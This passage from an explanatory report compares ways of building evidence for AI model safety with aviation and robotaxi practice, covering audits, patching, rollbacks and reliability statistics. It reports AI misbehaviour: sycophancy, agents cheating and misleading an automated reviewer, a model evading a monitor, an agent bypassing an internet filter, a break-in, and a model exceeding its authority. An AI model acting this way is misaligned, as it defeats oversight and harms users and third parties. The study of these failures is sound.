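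OpenAI said the results show the importance of auditing methods that go beyond the chain of thought. Researchers can still record the activations of a looped network, but they would need to check that tools developed on other designs work on it.

### Known patterns and unknown ones

Internal evidence is most convincing when a developer knows what to look for, because they can then plant examples and measure how often a tool finds the pattern and how often it raises a false alarm. Showing that a model contains no dangerous patterns is much harder, because the developer would also have to rule out patterns nobody has thought of.

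Suppose that there is a 10% chance that a new model has a serious hidden flaw, and that an audit which never accuses a sound model finds nothing. If the audit detects 80% of such flaws, the chance that the model has one falls to

(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9) ≈ 2.2%

If it detects only 20%, the chance is still about 8.2%. Auditors can measure the detection rate for planted flaws, but the rate for natural ones may be much lower.

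The tools also examine only part of what happens inside a model. Anthropic's text descriptions capture 60–80% of the variation in the activations they describe. A plan to deceive might account for very little of that variation, so the descriptions would not necessarily reveal 60–80% of dangerous plans.

Aircraft inspectors sometimes miss cracks, but they know roughly how small a crack their instruments can reliably find. Engineers can use the failure model for the metal to calculate how long a crack just below that size would take to become dangerous, and schedule the next inspection before then. Interpretability researchers cannot yet say how serious a flaw their tools could miss, or how long it would stay harmless.

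## Fixing failures quickly after deployment

Tests and audits miss some of a model's faults, which developers discover only after release. A developer that hosts its own model can then patch it within hours, whereas an aircraft maker may need months or years to redesign a part and fit it to every aircraft. A fast patch limits harm, but it makes a safety claim more trustworthy only if the developer can show that the patch worked and broke nothing else.

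### Kinds of patch

The main kinds are listed roughly from fastest to slowest. The delays are approximate and depend on how much testing the developer does first.

| Patch | What it changes | Typical delay | Failures it can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed instructions | The system prompt, which the model reads before every conversation | Hours | Those that the model avoids when told to |
| Rollback | The version in service, by restoring the previous one | About a day | Those that arrived with the latest update |
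| Added filter | The software around the model, which blocks certain inputs, outputs or actions | Hours for a simple rule, longer for a trained filter | Those that the filter can recognise |
| Further training | The weights, usually by a small amount | Days to weeks | Tendencies that the developer can show in examples or score automatically |
| Retraining | The weights, starting from an earlier saved version or from nothing | Weeks to months | Tendencies that began earlier in training |

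A new instruction fixes a failure only if the model follows it. In Anthropic's reruns of its 2026 incidents, an explicit prohibition stopped Claude Opus 4.7, but Claude Mythos 5 sometimes looked for a workaround even after being told that it was on the public internet.

A filter doesn't change the model's tendencies, so the failure can return wherever the filter doesn't apply. A rollback works even if nobody knows what caused the failure, as long as the cause arrived with the update. But it brings back any faults the update fixed.

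### Hosted models and released weights

The developer of a hosted model can replace it for all users from one place, whereas an aircraft maker can't correct its whole fleet that way. Users send their requests to the developer's servers, so once the model there is replaced, every new request goes to the replacement and users don't have to install anything. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a 2025 statement about a faulty update, put the number of people using ChatGPT at 500 million a week.

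A bad update spreads as easily as a good one. If every user depends on one model, a fault in it is a common-cause failure. Developers can reduce this risk by releasing an update to a small share of users first, but this helps only if they measure the right things.

Developers cannot recall open weights. They can publish a corrected version, but they can't make anyone switch to it, and people can keep running the old copies on their own computers and sharing them. Filters and instructions on the developer's servers don't protect these copies either. Aviation regulators, by contrast, can ground an aircraft until it is repaired.

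### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model that it offered in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the timeline:

- On Thursday 24 April, OpenAI began releasing the update. It finished the next day.
- By Sunday, it was clear that the new version was sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. It validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.
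- Late on Sunday night, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the harm.
- On Monday, it began restoring the previous version. This took about 24 hours, because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone. One used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users as an extra reward in training. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

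None of OpenAI's release tests measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. The standard tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response. User approval was a poor check for sycophancy because training had rewarded answers that pleased people, which helped cause the problem.

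Afterwards OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when the measurements look good.

OpenAI's rollback needed little new evidence because it restored a version that had already been in use. But that version may also have been sycophantic, though less so, and OpenAI planned further changes to its training and system prompts. Its account of the rollback gives no measurements of sycophancy before or after.

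### The 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX also got a quick fix at first. On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. A flight-control function called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down because of a false reading from a single sensor. Nine days after the crash, the FAA ordered crews to use a revised procedure if this happened (FAA, 2020). Much like a new system prompt, the order left the underlying software unchanged. It relied on pilots to recognise the failure and respond in time.

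The FAA meant this as an interim measure and told Boeing to work on the software. Four months after the order, before Boeing had finished, another 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157 people. The FAA grounded the aircraft three days later, on 13 March 2019, and kept it grounded for about 20 months, until 18 November 2020.

OpenAI's rollback took a few days and is closer to the grounding of the aircraft, since both withdrew the faulty product. The FAA took only three days to ground the aircraft after the second crash. Comparing the rollback with those 20 months would be misleading, because they were spent developing, testing and approving a corrected replacement. OpenAI's advantage was that it had a working older version ready for everyone, while airlines had to find other aircraft or cancel flights.

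#### What the extra time bought

Boeing first focused on when MCAS would activate and reset. As the review went on, the FAA looked more broadly at the system around it. In the final design, MCAS ignores the sensors if their readings differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It can act only once each time the nose rises too far, and it must leave the pilots enough control to counter it.

The review also found problems that neither crash had revealed. A very rare fault in a flight computer would have required the pilots to react quickly, so Boeing added a monitor that lets the two computers check each other. Some wires ran too close together to meet the FAA's rules, and Boeing separated them. A patch based only on the two crashes would probably have missed both problems.

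People outside Boeing also examined the fix. According to the FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2020), crews from four airlines took part in tests of pilots' workload, and a board of experts with no role in the original approval reviewed the changes. European regulators did their own design review, summarised in EASA's *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021).

FAA staff spent more than 60,000 hours on this work and analysed over 4,000 hours of Boeing's flight and simulator tests. The test hours alone could not have shown that the aircraft was safe enough. Even if they had all been failure-free flights with the final software, the rule of three would put the upper bound on the failure rate at about 1 in 1,300 hours. The FAA's confidence had to come mainly from understanding why the old design failed and how the new one would behave when parts of it broke.

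An AI developer could do some of this work much faster. It could restore the failed conversation, run the patched model on it 3,000 times, and do the same with hundreds of variations within a day or so. It would still need time to find out why the model failed and to have outsiders check the explanation.

### Whether trained fixes hold

Further training is the fastest patch that changes the model itself. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested whether AI agents could find such fixes by themselves for ten failures, including deception, sycophancy, jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training), invented facts and leaks of private information. An earlier agent, described in *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026), had already reduced sycophancy, political bias and one type of jailbreak.

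For each failure, five Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on a small open-weight model. They read earlier research, proposed a training method, tried it for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, and shared the results. They could not use test questions or copy answers from a stronger model.

The researchers scored each method on three to five benchmarks by how much of the possible improvement it achieved:

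closed = (score after training − score before) / (1 − score before)

A model that went from 0.6 to 0.8 would have closed half the gap to a perfect score of 1. The researchers then combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which punishes uneven results. If a method closed 50%, 50% and 2% of the gap on three benchmarks, its overall score would be

(0.5 × 0.5 × 0.02)^(1/3) ≈ 0.17

The ordinary average would be 0.34. A method that brought no improvement on one of the benchmarks scored zero overall.

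The fixes also had to work on tests that the agents had not been optimising for. For all ten failures, the top-ranked method beat the original model on a benchmark that the agents never saw. The researchers used this benchmark to choose which methods to test further, so the results from Petri, the automated auditing tool, are more independent. The chosen methods reduced the bad behaviour in almost all of the one-, three- and five-turn Petri audits. They also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

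A fix can reduce a failure without eliminating it. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap for deception. But in two sycophancy runs that Chen and colleagues used for comparison, the agents closed only about 23% and 29%.

#### Side effects and limits

The researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, maths or ability to follow instructions. The check was lenient because a method failed only if its 95% confidence interval lay entirely below the original model's. A method could still pass if it caused a small but real loss, or if it damaged an ability the researchers didn't measure.

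They also ran a trial on a much more capable model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to fix all ten failures in it at once. Sonnet 5 could only create training data, and the researchers rejected any attempt that made one of the failures significantly worse, increased refusals of harmless requests or made the model more likely to recognise tests. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best one scored 65% in Petri audits, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8, and used only about 2,400 examples. However, Sonnet 5 had been optimising for these same audits, so the score probably overstates how well the fix works.

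Reviewers found that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method, hoping to score higher by chance. In eight of the attempts, agents tried to mislead the automated reviewer about a forbidden plan. None of the methods the researchers reported came from cheating, but an agent that hid its cheating better could have made a patch look more effective than it was.

The researchers did not test whether the fixes would survive extensive further training on other tasks. A developer that keeps updating its model would need to repeat the tests after each update. The approach also requires a benchmark for the failure. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy in April 2025, so agents like these would have had no benchmark score to improve.

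### Patches that cause new faults

A narrow patch may improve test results and little else. When Chen and colleagues had the agents optimise for a single benchmark, the improvement did not generalise. Fixing one failure can also worsen another. Chen and colleagues cite evidence that consistency training, which teaches a model to answer the same way despite irrelevant changes to the prompt, can reinforce the model's existing bad tendencies. New versions of released models show similar trade-offs. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 had mixed results on harmful requests in longer conversations.

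Programmers have the same trouble with ordinary software. In *Characteristics, Root Causes, and Detection of Incomplete Security Bug Fixes*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied security fixes in the Linux operating system. They call a fix incomplete if it misses part of the original fault, repairs it badly or introduces a new one. In *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?*, an earlier study of several large operating systems, Yin, Yuan and colleagues found that roughly 15–25% of the fixes they examined were wrong. But nobody can read a change to a model's weights the way programmers can read the lines of code they have changed.

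The classic argument against patching everything comes from Edward Adams, who in 1984 analysed faults that customers had reported in IBM software. According to *Taking Software Seriously* (Ladkin, 2005), a third of the reports concerned faults that would cause a failure less than once in 5,000 years of use. Adams concluded that most of the benefit of preventive patching came from removing a few frequent faults early, and that after that the typical user did better to patch a fault only after it caused trouble.

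An invented example shows why. Suppose that a fault causes one failure in 5,000 years of use, and that the patch has a 10% chance of introducing a new fault that causes one failure in 100 years. The patch removes 0.0002 failures per year and adds, on average,

0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 failures per year

so it makes the software less reliable. Having millions of users doesn't change this comparison, because it multiplies both numbers equally.

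Adams's reasoning doesn't apply to every rare fault in an AI model. He treated failures as random events, but once someone publishes a working jailbreak, a failure that almost never happened by chance may happen thousands of times a day. A rare fault that could kill people is also worth fixing even if the patch causes some minor ones. If a fault is both rare and mild, a developer may do better to fix it in the next planned version, which it will have to test thoroughly anyway.

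Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, argue that a bad fix can reduce reliability by any amount, and that the only way to gain confidence in a fix seems to be to run the software for a long time without seeing the fix cause a failure. Finding and fixing faults one by one also brings diminishing returns, because the faults that cause failures most often tend to show up first. In their example of a military control system, total testing time rose nearly twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but the average time between failures rose less than fourfold.

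AI developers can get through much of that running time quickly by replaying stored conversations on the patched model, but this only tests it in situations that have come up before.

### When speed helps

A fast fix is most useful when people notice the failure soon, the harm is reversible and the patch removes the cause. OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o nearly met these conditions. Users and staff noticed the sycophancy within days, and restoring the old version removed whatever the update had introduced. But the rollback didn't undo the consequences for anyone who had already acted on the model's bad advice.

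A fast patch helps little if the failure goes unnoticed for months. One of Anthropic's 2026 incidents went unnoticed for seven months. If the repair had taken another month, shortening it to a day would have cut exposure from eight months to about seven. For failures like this, better monitoring would help much more than faster patching.

Even an immediate patch comes too late for the first victims of irreversible harm. Although OpenAI could stop the agents that broke into Hugging Face, it could not undo the break-in. When a model could cause such harm, its developer needs good evidence of safety before running it, as an aircraft maker does before the first passenger flight.

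OpenAI's decisions in the following months fit this reasoning. On 20 September 2026, an agent in one of its training runs got past a filter on internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), the company stopped that run and paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. It could have patched the filter within hours, but the agent would still have tended to look for other ways around its restrictions.

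Later that month, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says OpenAI found before release that the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorised to do. An agent that exceeds its authority may damage other people's systems, and adding an instruction is a weak remedy for a model that doesn't reliably follow instructions. If OpenAI had released the model and patched each failure as it appeared, its customers and anyone else whose systems the agents could reach would have been left to discover the remaining failures.

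## Whether deployment volume makes up for a short operating history

Releasing a model exposes people to its remaining faults, but it also builds a record of how the model behaves in use. For a popular model, this record grows so fast that a developer might argue that volume makes up for a short history. As an invented example, suppose an aircraft type has 5,000 planes in service and each makes five flights a day, or about 9 million flights a year in total. A model that handles 1.2 billion conversations a week would get as many uses in that week as the aircraft type makes flights in about 130 years.

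The same volume makes a given failure rate less acceptable, because more use produces more failures. Littlewood and Strigini cite a calculation that if critical aircraft systems fail once per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. A model that failed once per billion conversations, and handled about a billion a week, would fail about once a week.

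### How little a clean record proves

The three billion failure-free hours needed to demonstrate aviation's target would take one unit about 340,000 years. Butler and Finelli set out the problem in 1993 in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. For a stricter target, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight, they calculated that testers should expect to wait 1.14 million years for the first failure with one unit and 114 years with 10,000.

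Fixing faults as they appear doesn't avoid this limit. Butler and Finelli used test records from six programs to extrapolate how the failure rate fell with each fix, then estimated how long it would take to find the last fault that had to be fixed before each program met the target. The estimates ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

Butler and Finelli did find an exception for slow systems. Flight software may handle ten inputs a second, so a ten-hour flight gives it 360,000 chances to fail. If a system received only one input a day and each test took a tenth of a second, about 1.3 years of testing could show that it met the same target. A language model is closer to this case than flight software is, because each user sends only a few messages at a time and the developer can run thousands of conversations at once. But they also warned that testers must check whether each answer is correct,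 which often takes longer than producing it and is usually the harder part with a language model.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar limit by asking how confident an observer should be. Suppose that all anyone knows about a system is that it has run for t₀ hours without failing. On their assumptions, the chance that it runs for another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

so the odds are even that it will last as long again. Anyone who claims more than this must have had good reasons for confidence before the testing began. Safety guidelines for the UK nuclear industry took the point seriously at the time. Nobody could assume that safety-critical software failed less often than once in 10,000 demands. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, recommends statistical testing of software but recognises that it can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability, according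 to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*.

### Driverless cars

Running many copies of a system at once reduces the time needed to build up an operating history. Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated in *Driving to Safety* that driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they kill no more people per mile than human drivers, given the American rate of 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years. Kalra (2016) pointed out in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* that 10,000 cars would take about six weeks.

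Measuring the death rate takes far more driving than showing that it is below a limit. To estimate it to within 20%, researchers would need to observe about 96 deaths. At the rate for human drivers, that would take 8.8 billion miles.

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has nearly reached the first of these distances. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, according to its safety data. In March, Waymo said they were driving over 4 million miles a week.

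Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths. The second figure is based on about three Waymo crashes, against about 58 expected from human drivers. Three is a small number, but it is enough to show a large reduction, probably between 85% and 99% if the human figure is exact. Waymo still hasn't driven far enough to analyse fatal crashes separately, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. Human drivers would average only about three deaths over that distance.

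Even for cars, a fair comparison takes a lot of work. Human drivers have 6.7 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and just under 2 in Phoenix, so Waymo adjusts the human figures to match where its cars drive. The comparison covers surface streets but not motorways. The cities all get little snow, so hundreds of millions of miles provide almost no evidence about driving in it.

An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by US car insurers, reached a broadly similar conclusion. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 68% fewer crashes of the kind that people normally report to the police. Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026) notes that the researchers had to judge which crashes met that standard, and that the result rests on 64 of them.

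The two analyses differ on where the cars do best. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports that the institute found reductions of 76% in Phoenix and 35% in San Francisco, but a slightly higher crash rate than human drivers in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo's own data on injury crashes show reductions of 71% in Phoenix and 90% in San Francisco. The analyses cover different years and kinds of crash, so both may be right. But a developer could make the same system look much better or worse by choosing which failures to count.

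### What 14.4 billion conversations can show

A model's conversations are harder to count than a car's miles. The following example uses invented numbers to show how much the count can shrink. A model handles 1.2 billion conversations a week for 12 weeks, and its developer finds no case of a certain serious failure. That makes 14.4 billion conversations, and the rule of three puts the upper bound on the failure rate at

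3 / 14.4 billion ≈ 2 in 10 billion

This bound treats every conversation as an independent trial that someone checked. If software instead reviews a random 1% of conversations and would catch the failure half the time, the developer has effectively checked 0.5% of them, or 72 million. The bound then rises to about 4 in 100 million.

Those 72 million are not independent either. Thousands of students ask for help with the same kind of essay, and one company's agent may process similar invoices all day. Suppose that the checked conversations fall into 14,400 groups of similar use, with 5,000 in each. A standard correction from survey statistics is

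effective sample = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

where n is the total number checked, m is the number in each group, and r is the correlation between outcomes in the same group. If r is 0.01, this gives

72 million / (1 + 4,999 × 0.01) ≈ 1.4 million

and the bound rises to about 2 in a million, some 10,000 times the original figure.

Even a correlation of 0.01 matters when the groups are large. For a rare failure, the correlation r is roughly the failure rate within the groups where the failure happens at all. An r of 0.01 could therefore describe a failure that occurs in 1% of conversations in a few kinds of use and never in the rest. Checking 5,000 conversations in an affected group would turn up about 50 failures, so the developer would almost certainly notice the problem, and checking another 5,000 in the same group would add very little.

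The number of groups matters much more. If 14,400 groups show no failures, then by the rule of three at most about 1 group in 4,800 is affected. With a 1% failure rate within affected groups, the overall rate is again at most about 2 in a million.

| What the developer counts | Sample | Upper bound on failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 14.4 billion | 0.0002 in a million |
| Those effectively checked | 72 million | 0.04 in a million |
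| The same, corrected for similarity | 1.41 million | 2.1 in a million |
| Twice as many conversations in the same groups | 1.43 million | 2.1 in a million |
| Twice as many groups of the same size | 2.82 million | 1.1 in a million |

However many conversations the developer adds to the same groups, the effective sample can't exceed 14,400 / 0.01, or 1.44 million.

The correction is approximate, because statisticians designed it for estimating averages and because real groups vary in size and overlap. The value of r is also a guess, since nobody can measure how failures cluster before seeing any. The bound would be 0.25 in a million if r were 0.001 and 21 in a million if r were 0.1.

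A bound of 2 in a million is still about 500 times lower than the one a developer gets from 3,000 clean tests. So volume helps, but much less than the raw count suggests. At 1.2 billion conversations a week, a failure rate at that bound would mean about 2,500 serious failures every week.

### Failures that a large record can miss

Waymo's sensors detect collisions, and US regulators require the company to report them. When a conversation with an AI model goes wrong, it may leave no comparable record. Users may never notice that the code they received is insecure, and a user who gets help with a crime won't report it.

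Checks that miss failures at random weaken the estimate only slightly. If the developer's checks in the example caught only a tenth as many failures, each group would still contain 500 effective checks, and the bound would rise only to about 2.5 in a million. Systematic misses are much worse, because if the checking software always accepts a certain kind of bad answer, the effective sample for that failure is zero at any deployment volume. Anthropic's monitor came close to this when Claude Mythos 5's reasoning misled it.

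#### New uses and rare opportunities

A failure rate also describes a system in a particular setting. Littlewood and Strigini point out that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knew how to convert a failure rate measured in one setting into a rate for another. A language model's operational profile can change within weeks, as users find new uses for it and developers connect it to new tools.

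Suppose a model fails in one of every 100,000 conversations where it controls a web browser and never fails in others. If browser use grows from 1% of conversations to 20%, the overall failure rate rises from 0.1 to 2 per million conversations, although the model hasn't changed. Breaking the record down by type of use would reveal this in advance.

Some failures are possible in only a few conversations. For example, a model cannot misuse a company's payment system unless someone has given it access. If 1 in 100,000 of the 14.4 billion conversations involved access to something the model could seriously damage, only 144,000 would be relevant to such failures. Even if those conversations were all independent and someone had checked every one, the bound would be about 21 in a million.

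Engineers deal with the same problem in emergency equipment by measuring failures per demand rather than per hour. A reactor's shutdown system may sit idle for years, and those years provide little evidence about whether it will work when needed. Developers can likewise count how often a model had a real chance to do a particular kind of harm. If the model has never had that chance, developers have no record to judge it by.

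#### Slow harms

Some harms take time to appear, no matter how many people use a model. A person might become dependent on a chatbot over many months, or an attacker might exploit a flaw in AI-written code a year after someone installed it. Watching a million people for 12 weeks doesn't show what will happen to them over a year. To find these harms, the developer has to follow the same people or the same code for longer, and may have replaced the model by then.

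#### One failure across every copy

The most dangerous failures may affect many conversations at once. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of US telephone switches, which reportedly met a requirement of no more than three minutes of downtime a year. This record came from many copies in service and lasted until a large outage on 15 January 1990.

Copies of a model share the same weights, so a single event, such as a widely published attack, could cause trouble in all of them. For this kind of failure, the relevant exposure is the number of such events, or at best the length of time in service. Twelve weeks without one is a record of 12 weeks, whether the model handled a thousand conversations or 14.4 billion. With no other evidence, Littlewood and Strigini's formula would put the chance of getting through the next year at

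12 / (12 + 52) ≈ 19%

People know more than that about any real model, and the true chance may be much higher. But the extra confidence has to come from something other than the number of conversations.

An average can also hide a serious event that has already happened. Phil Koopman, a vehicle safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that overall safety figures can serve as publicity that plays down unusual cases, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026). A system can prevent many ordinary accidents and still cause a new kind that no human driver would. The worst failures of AI models could be far larger than a car crash, so developers should report severe incidents individually alongside the average.

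### Carrying evidence over to a new version

Even a good record describes the version that produced it, and versions change quickly. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and followed it with GPT-6.2 Astra within about three months. Zvi's newsletter on the new version also lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and two new Google models, Gemini 4 Hydrogen and Neon. At this pace, a version's successor may arrive after about 12 weeks, the same period as in the example, so the developer would have the best evidence about a model just as it stops being the newest.

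Waymo has the same problem, because its 271 million miles come from a series of software releases. The company evaluates each release before deployment through a separate safety case, then uses the crash record to check whether that process works. It doesn't use the total mileage to show that its next release is safe. This approach is sensible because a record from earlier versions can support confidence in how a developer tests and approves its systems, even if it can't show that a particular new one is safe.

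That support grows slowly. Littlewood and Strigini consider a development method that has succeeded n times out of n. If nothing else is known and each attempt has the same chance of success, the probability that the next one succeeds is

(n + 1) / (n + 2)

After ten good releases, this gives an 11/12 chance that the next will be good and an 8% chance that it will be bad. They consider even this optimistic, because it assumes the new product resembles the old ones, and nobody has a convincing measure of similarity between programs.

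Aircraft designers often keep changes small so they can show which parts of the old operating record still apply. This works when they understand how the aircraft's components affect one another. Further training may change every weight in a network, and a small change to the weights doesn't guarantee a small change in behaviour.

#### A cautious calculation

Conservative Bayesian methods can give old evidence some credit without assuming too much. Bayesian statistics starts with a degree of belief and updates it as evidence arrives. The conservative version uses only the beliefs someone can justify and assumes the worst about the rest. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) hold that experts can rarely be certain of a safety claim, so a safety argument has to account for their doubt.

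Suppose that the old version fails in 2 conversations per million, and the developer is 95% confident that the new version is no worse. In the worst case, the other 5% stands for a model that fails every time. Before any testing, the chance that a given conversation fails could therefore be as high as

0.95 × 0.000002 + 0.05 × 1 ≈ 5%

The old version's billions of conversations have made almost no difference. But a handful of tests would expose a model that always fails. After n clean and independent trials, the worst remaining possibility is a failure rate of about 1/n, which is high enough to matter and would still escape notice about 37% of the time. The doubt then adds only about

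0.05 × 0.37 × 1/n ≈ 0.019/n

to the chance of failure. The total falls quickly as the developer tests the new version:

| Clean trials of the new version | Worst-case chance that a conversation fails |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5% |
| 1,000 | 21 in a million |
| 10,000 | 3.9 in a million |
| 100,000 | 2.2 in a million |

With 10,000 clean trials and no earlier record, the rule of three would give an upper bound on the failure rate of 300 in a million. The two figures measure slightly different things, but the earlier record clearly helps if the developer's confidence is justified. Automated testing and replayed conversations could supply 10,000 trials in a day, though they would have to cover the same mix of situations as real use.

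The weak point is the 95% confidence, which a developer could claim under Littlewood and Strigini's formula only after 18 updates in a row that were no worse than the version before. One bad update among the 18 would reduce that confidence to 90%. Bad updates do happen, as OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o showed.

A new version of a model can match its predecessor overall and still be worse in one area, as Claude Opus 5.5 was. A developer that wants to reuse evidence from the older version therefore needs to check that the new one is no worse on each serious kind of failure.

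### Measuring rare harms in live traffic

Deployment volume is most useful for measuring harms that occur in a small share of use but still affect many people. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated from ChatGPT's live traffic that in a given week, about 0.15% of users had conversations that included explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. That is about 150,000 and 70,000 people, respectively, for every 100 million weekly users.

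The signs of psychosis or mania appeared in about 1 in 10,000 messages. A tester with 3,000 randomly chosen messages would probably see none. To estimate this rate to within 20%, a developer needs about 96 cases, the same number as in Kalra and Paddock's calculation for road deaths. Finding that many cases takes roughly a million independent messages, while the road-death estimate takes 8.8 billion miles of driving. A popular service handles a million messages very quickly, and its developer can sample from many users to reduce the problem of similar conversations.

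These figures describe what users say to the model, and the model does not fail in most such conversations. The developer also has to judge how the model responded. OpenAI estimated that an update to GPT-5 had reduced unsatisfactory responses in these sensitive areas by 65% to 80%.

High deployment volume also makes it easier to compare versions. Suppose one version gives a harmful answer in 1 of every 10,000 messages and its successor does so half as often. In 10 million independent messages for each, the developer would expect about 1,000 harmful answers from the old version and 500 from the new one, a difference far too large to be due to chance. The developer can make the comparison fair by randomly assigning users to the two versions during the same weeks.

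Such rare cases are hard to measure accurately. OpenAI warned that small differences in method could have a large effect on its estimates. In a hypothetical example, 1 in 10,000 messages is a true case, and a classifier finds 90% of these but also wrongly flags 2 in every 10,000 other messages. It would flag about 2.9 messages in 10,000, nearly three times the true number.

Developers can correct for flagging errors by having experts label a random sample of flagged messages to estimate the share of false alarms, and a much larger sample of unflagged messages to look for missed cases. The experts may also disagree with one another. Clinicians who scored the model's responses for OpenAI agreed 71% to 77% of the time.

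## Whether these advantages can replace a physical failure model

A record of use, however long, is mostly evidence about situations like those already in it. Aircraft engineers can use physical failure models to predict failures in situations the record doesn't cover. Neural networks have no equivalent, so AI developers need another way to make these predictions.

### What a fatigue model supplies

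Suppose that an engineer wants to know how long a metal bracket will survive a repeated stress of 100 megapascals (MPa). Testing at that stress would take too long, so the engineer breaks 20 brackets at each of three higher stresses. In this invented example, the typical lives are:

| Stress | Cycles before the bracket breaks |
|---|---|
| 400 MPa (measured) | 10,000 |
| 300 MPa (measured) | 42,000 |
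| 200 MPa (measured) | 320,000 |
| 100 MPa (predicted) | 10.2 million |

The measured lives fit the formula

N = 10,000 × (400/S)^5

where S is the stress and N is the number of cycles. Halving the stress multiplies the life by 2^5, or 32. Many metals follow a formula of this shape over a wide range of stresses, so the engineer can use it to predict the life at 100 MPa.

Brackets tested at the same stress don't all break at the same time. Suppose that the base-10 logarithms of their lives follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2. Then 999 in 1,000 brackets will outlast the typical life divided by

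10^(3.09 × 0.2) ≈ 4.15

which comes to about 2.5 million cycles at 100 MPa. The engineer would retire the bracket then or earlier, since 60 broken brackets can't confirm exactly how the weakest one in a thousand behaves.

Engineers know the mechanism behind the formula. Without that knowledge, the formula would be just a curve fitted to data, like the O-ring formula that Feynman criticised. Each cycle opens tiny cracks a little further, and stress concentrates at their tips. Sharp corners, scratches and salt water therefore shorten a bracket's life, while its colour makes no difference. Engineers also know that the formula stops working at stresses high enough to bend the metal permanently.

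A fatigue model therefore supplies extrapolation to untested conditions, a margin to cover the scatter, and knowledge of which conditions matter.

Byrnes's *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* describes how engineers predict a whole system's performance from the properties of its parts, then design tests that produce many measurements to compare with the predictions. A bracket that cracks where and when the model predicted is much better evidence for the model than one that merely survives. A mismatch can reveal something the model leaves out, even if the part passes the test. Some of Byrnes's former colleagues built a component for the Parker Solar Probe that worked on its first trip into the sun's outer atmosphere, although nobody could have tested it there beforehand.

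### Extrapolating from statistics and trends

Jones and colleagues' tail-fitting method extrapolates from a thousand queries to a hundred thousand of the same kind. A developer could base a margin on the method's past errors, but those errors were large, so the margin would have to be wide. The method doesn't identify which conditions matter, so a new group of users or a new tool can make the forecast useless.

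Byrnes distinguishes reliability from robustness. When a commenter suggested aiming for a 99.99% success rate on narrow tasks, Byrnes replied that a car could be that reliable on a warm, dry indoor track and still fail in cold rain. Language models can be reliable in this sense, but nobody has made one that resists every jailbreak.

Scaling trends are closer to a fatigue curve. A developer trains several small models, measures how some property changes with size, and extends the trend to a larger model. One property that developers can measure this way is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. If p is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, then

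perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 in 8 would have a perplexity of 8. According to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), OpenAI proposed in November 2026 that the industry use perplexity, alongside other evaluations, to set capability thresholds. Under the proposal, developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before crossing each threshold.

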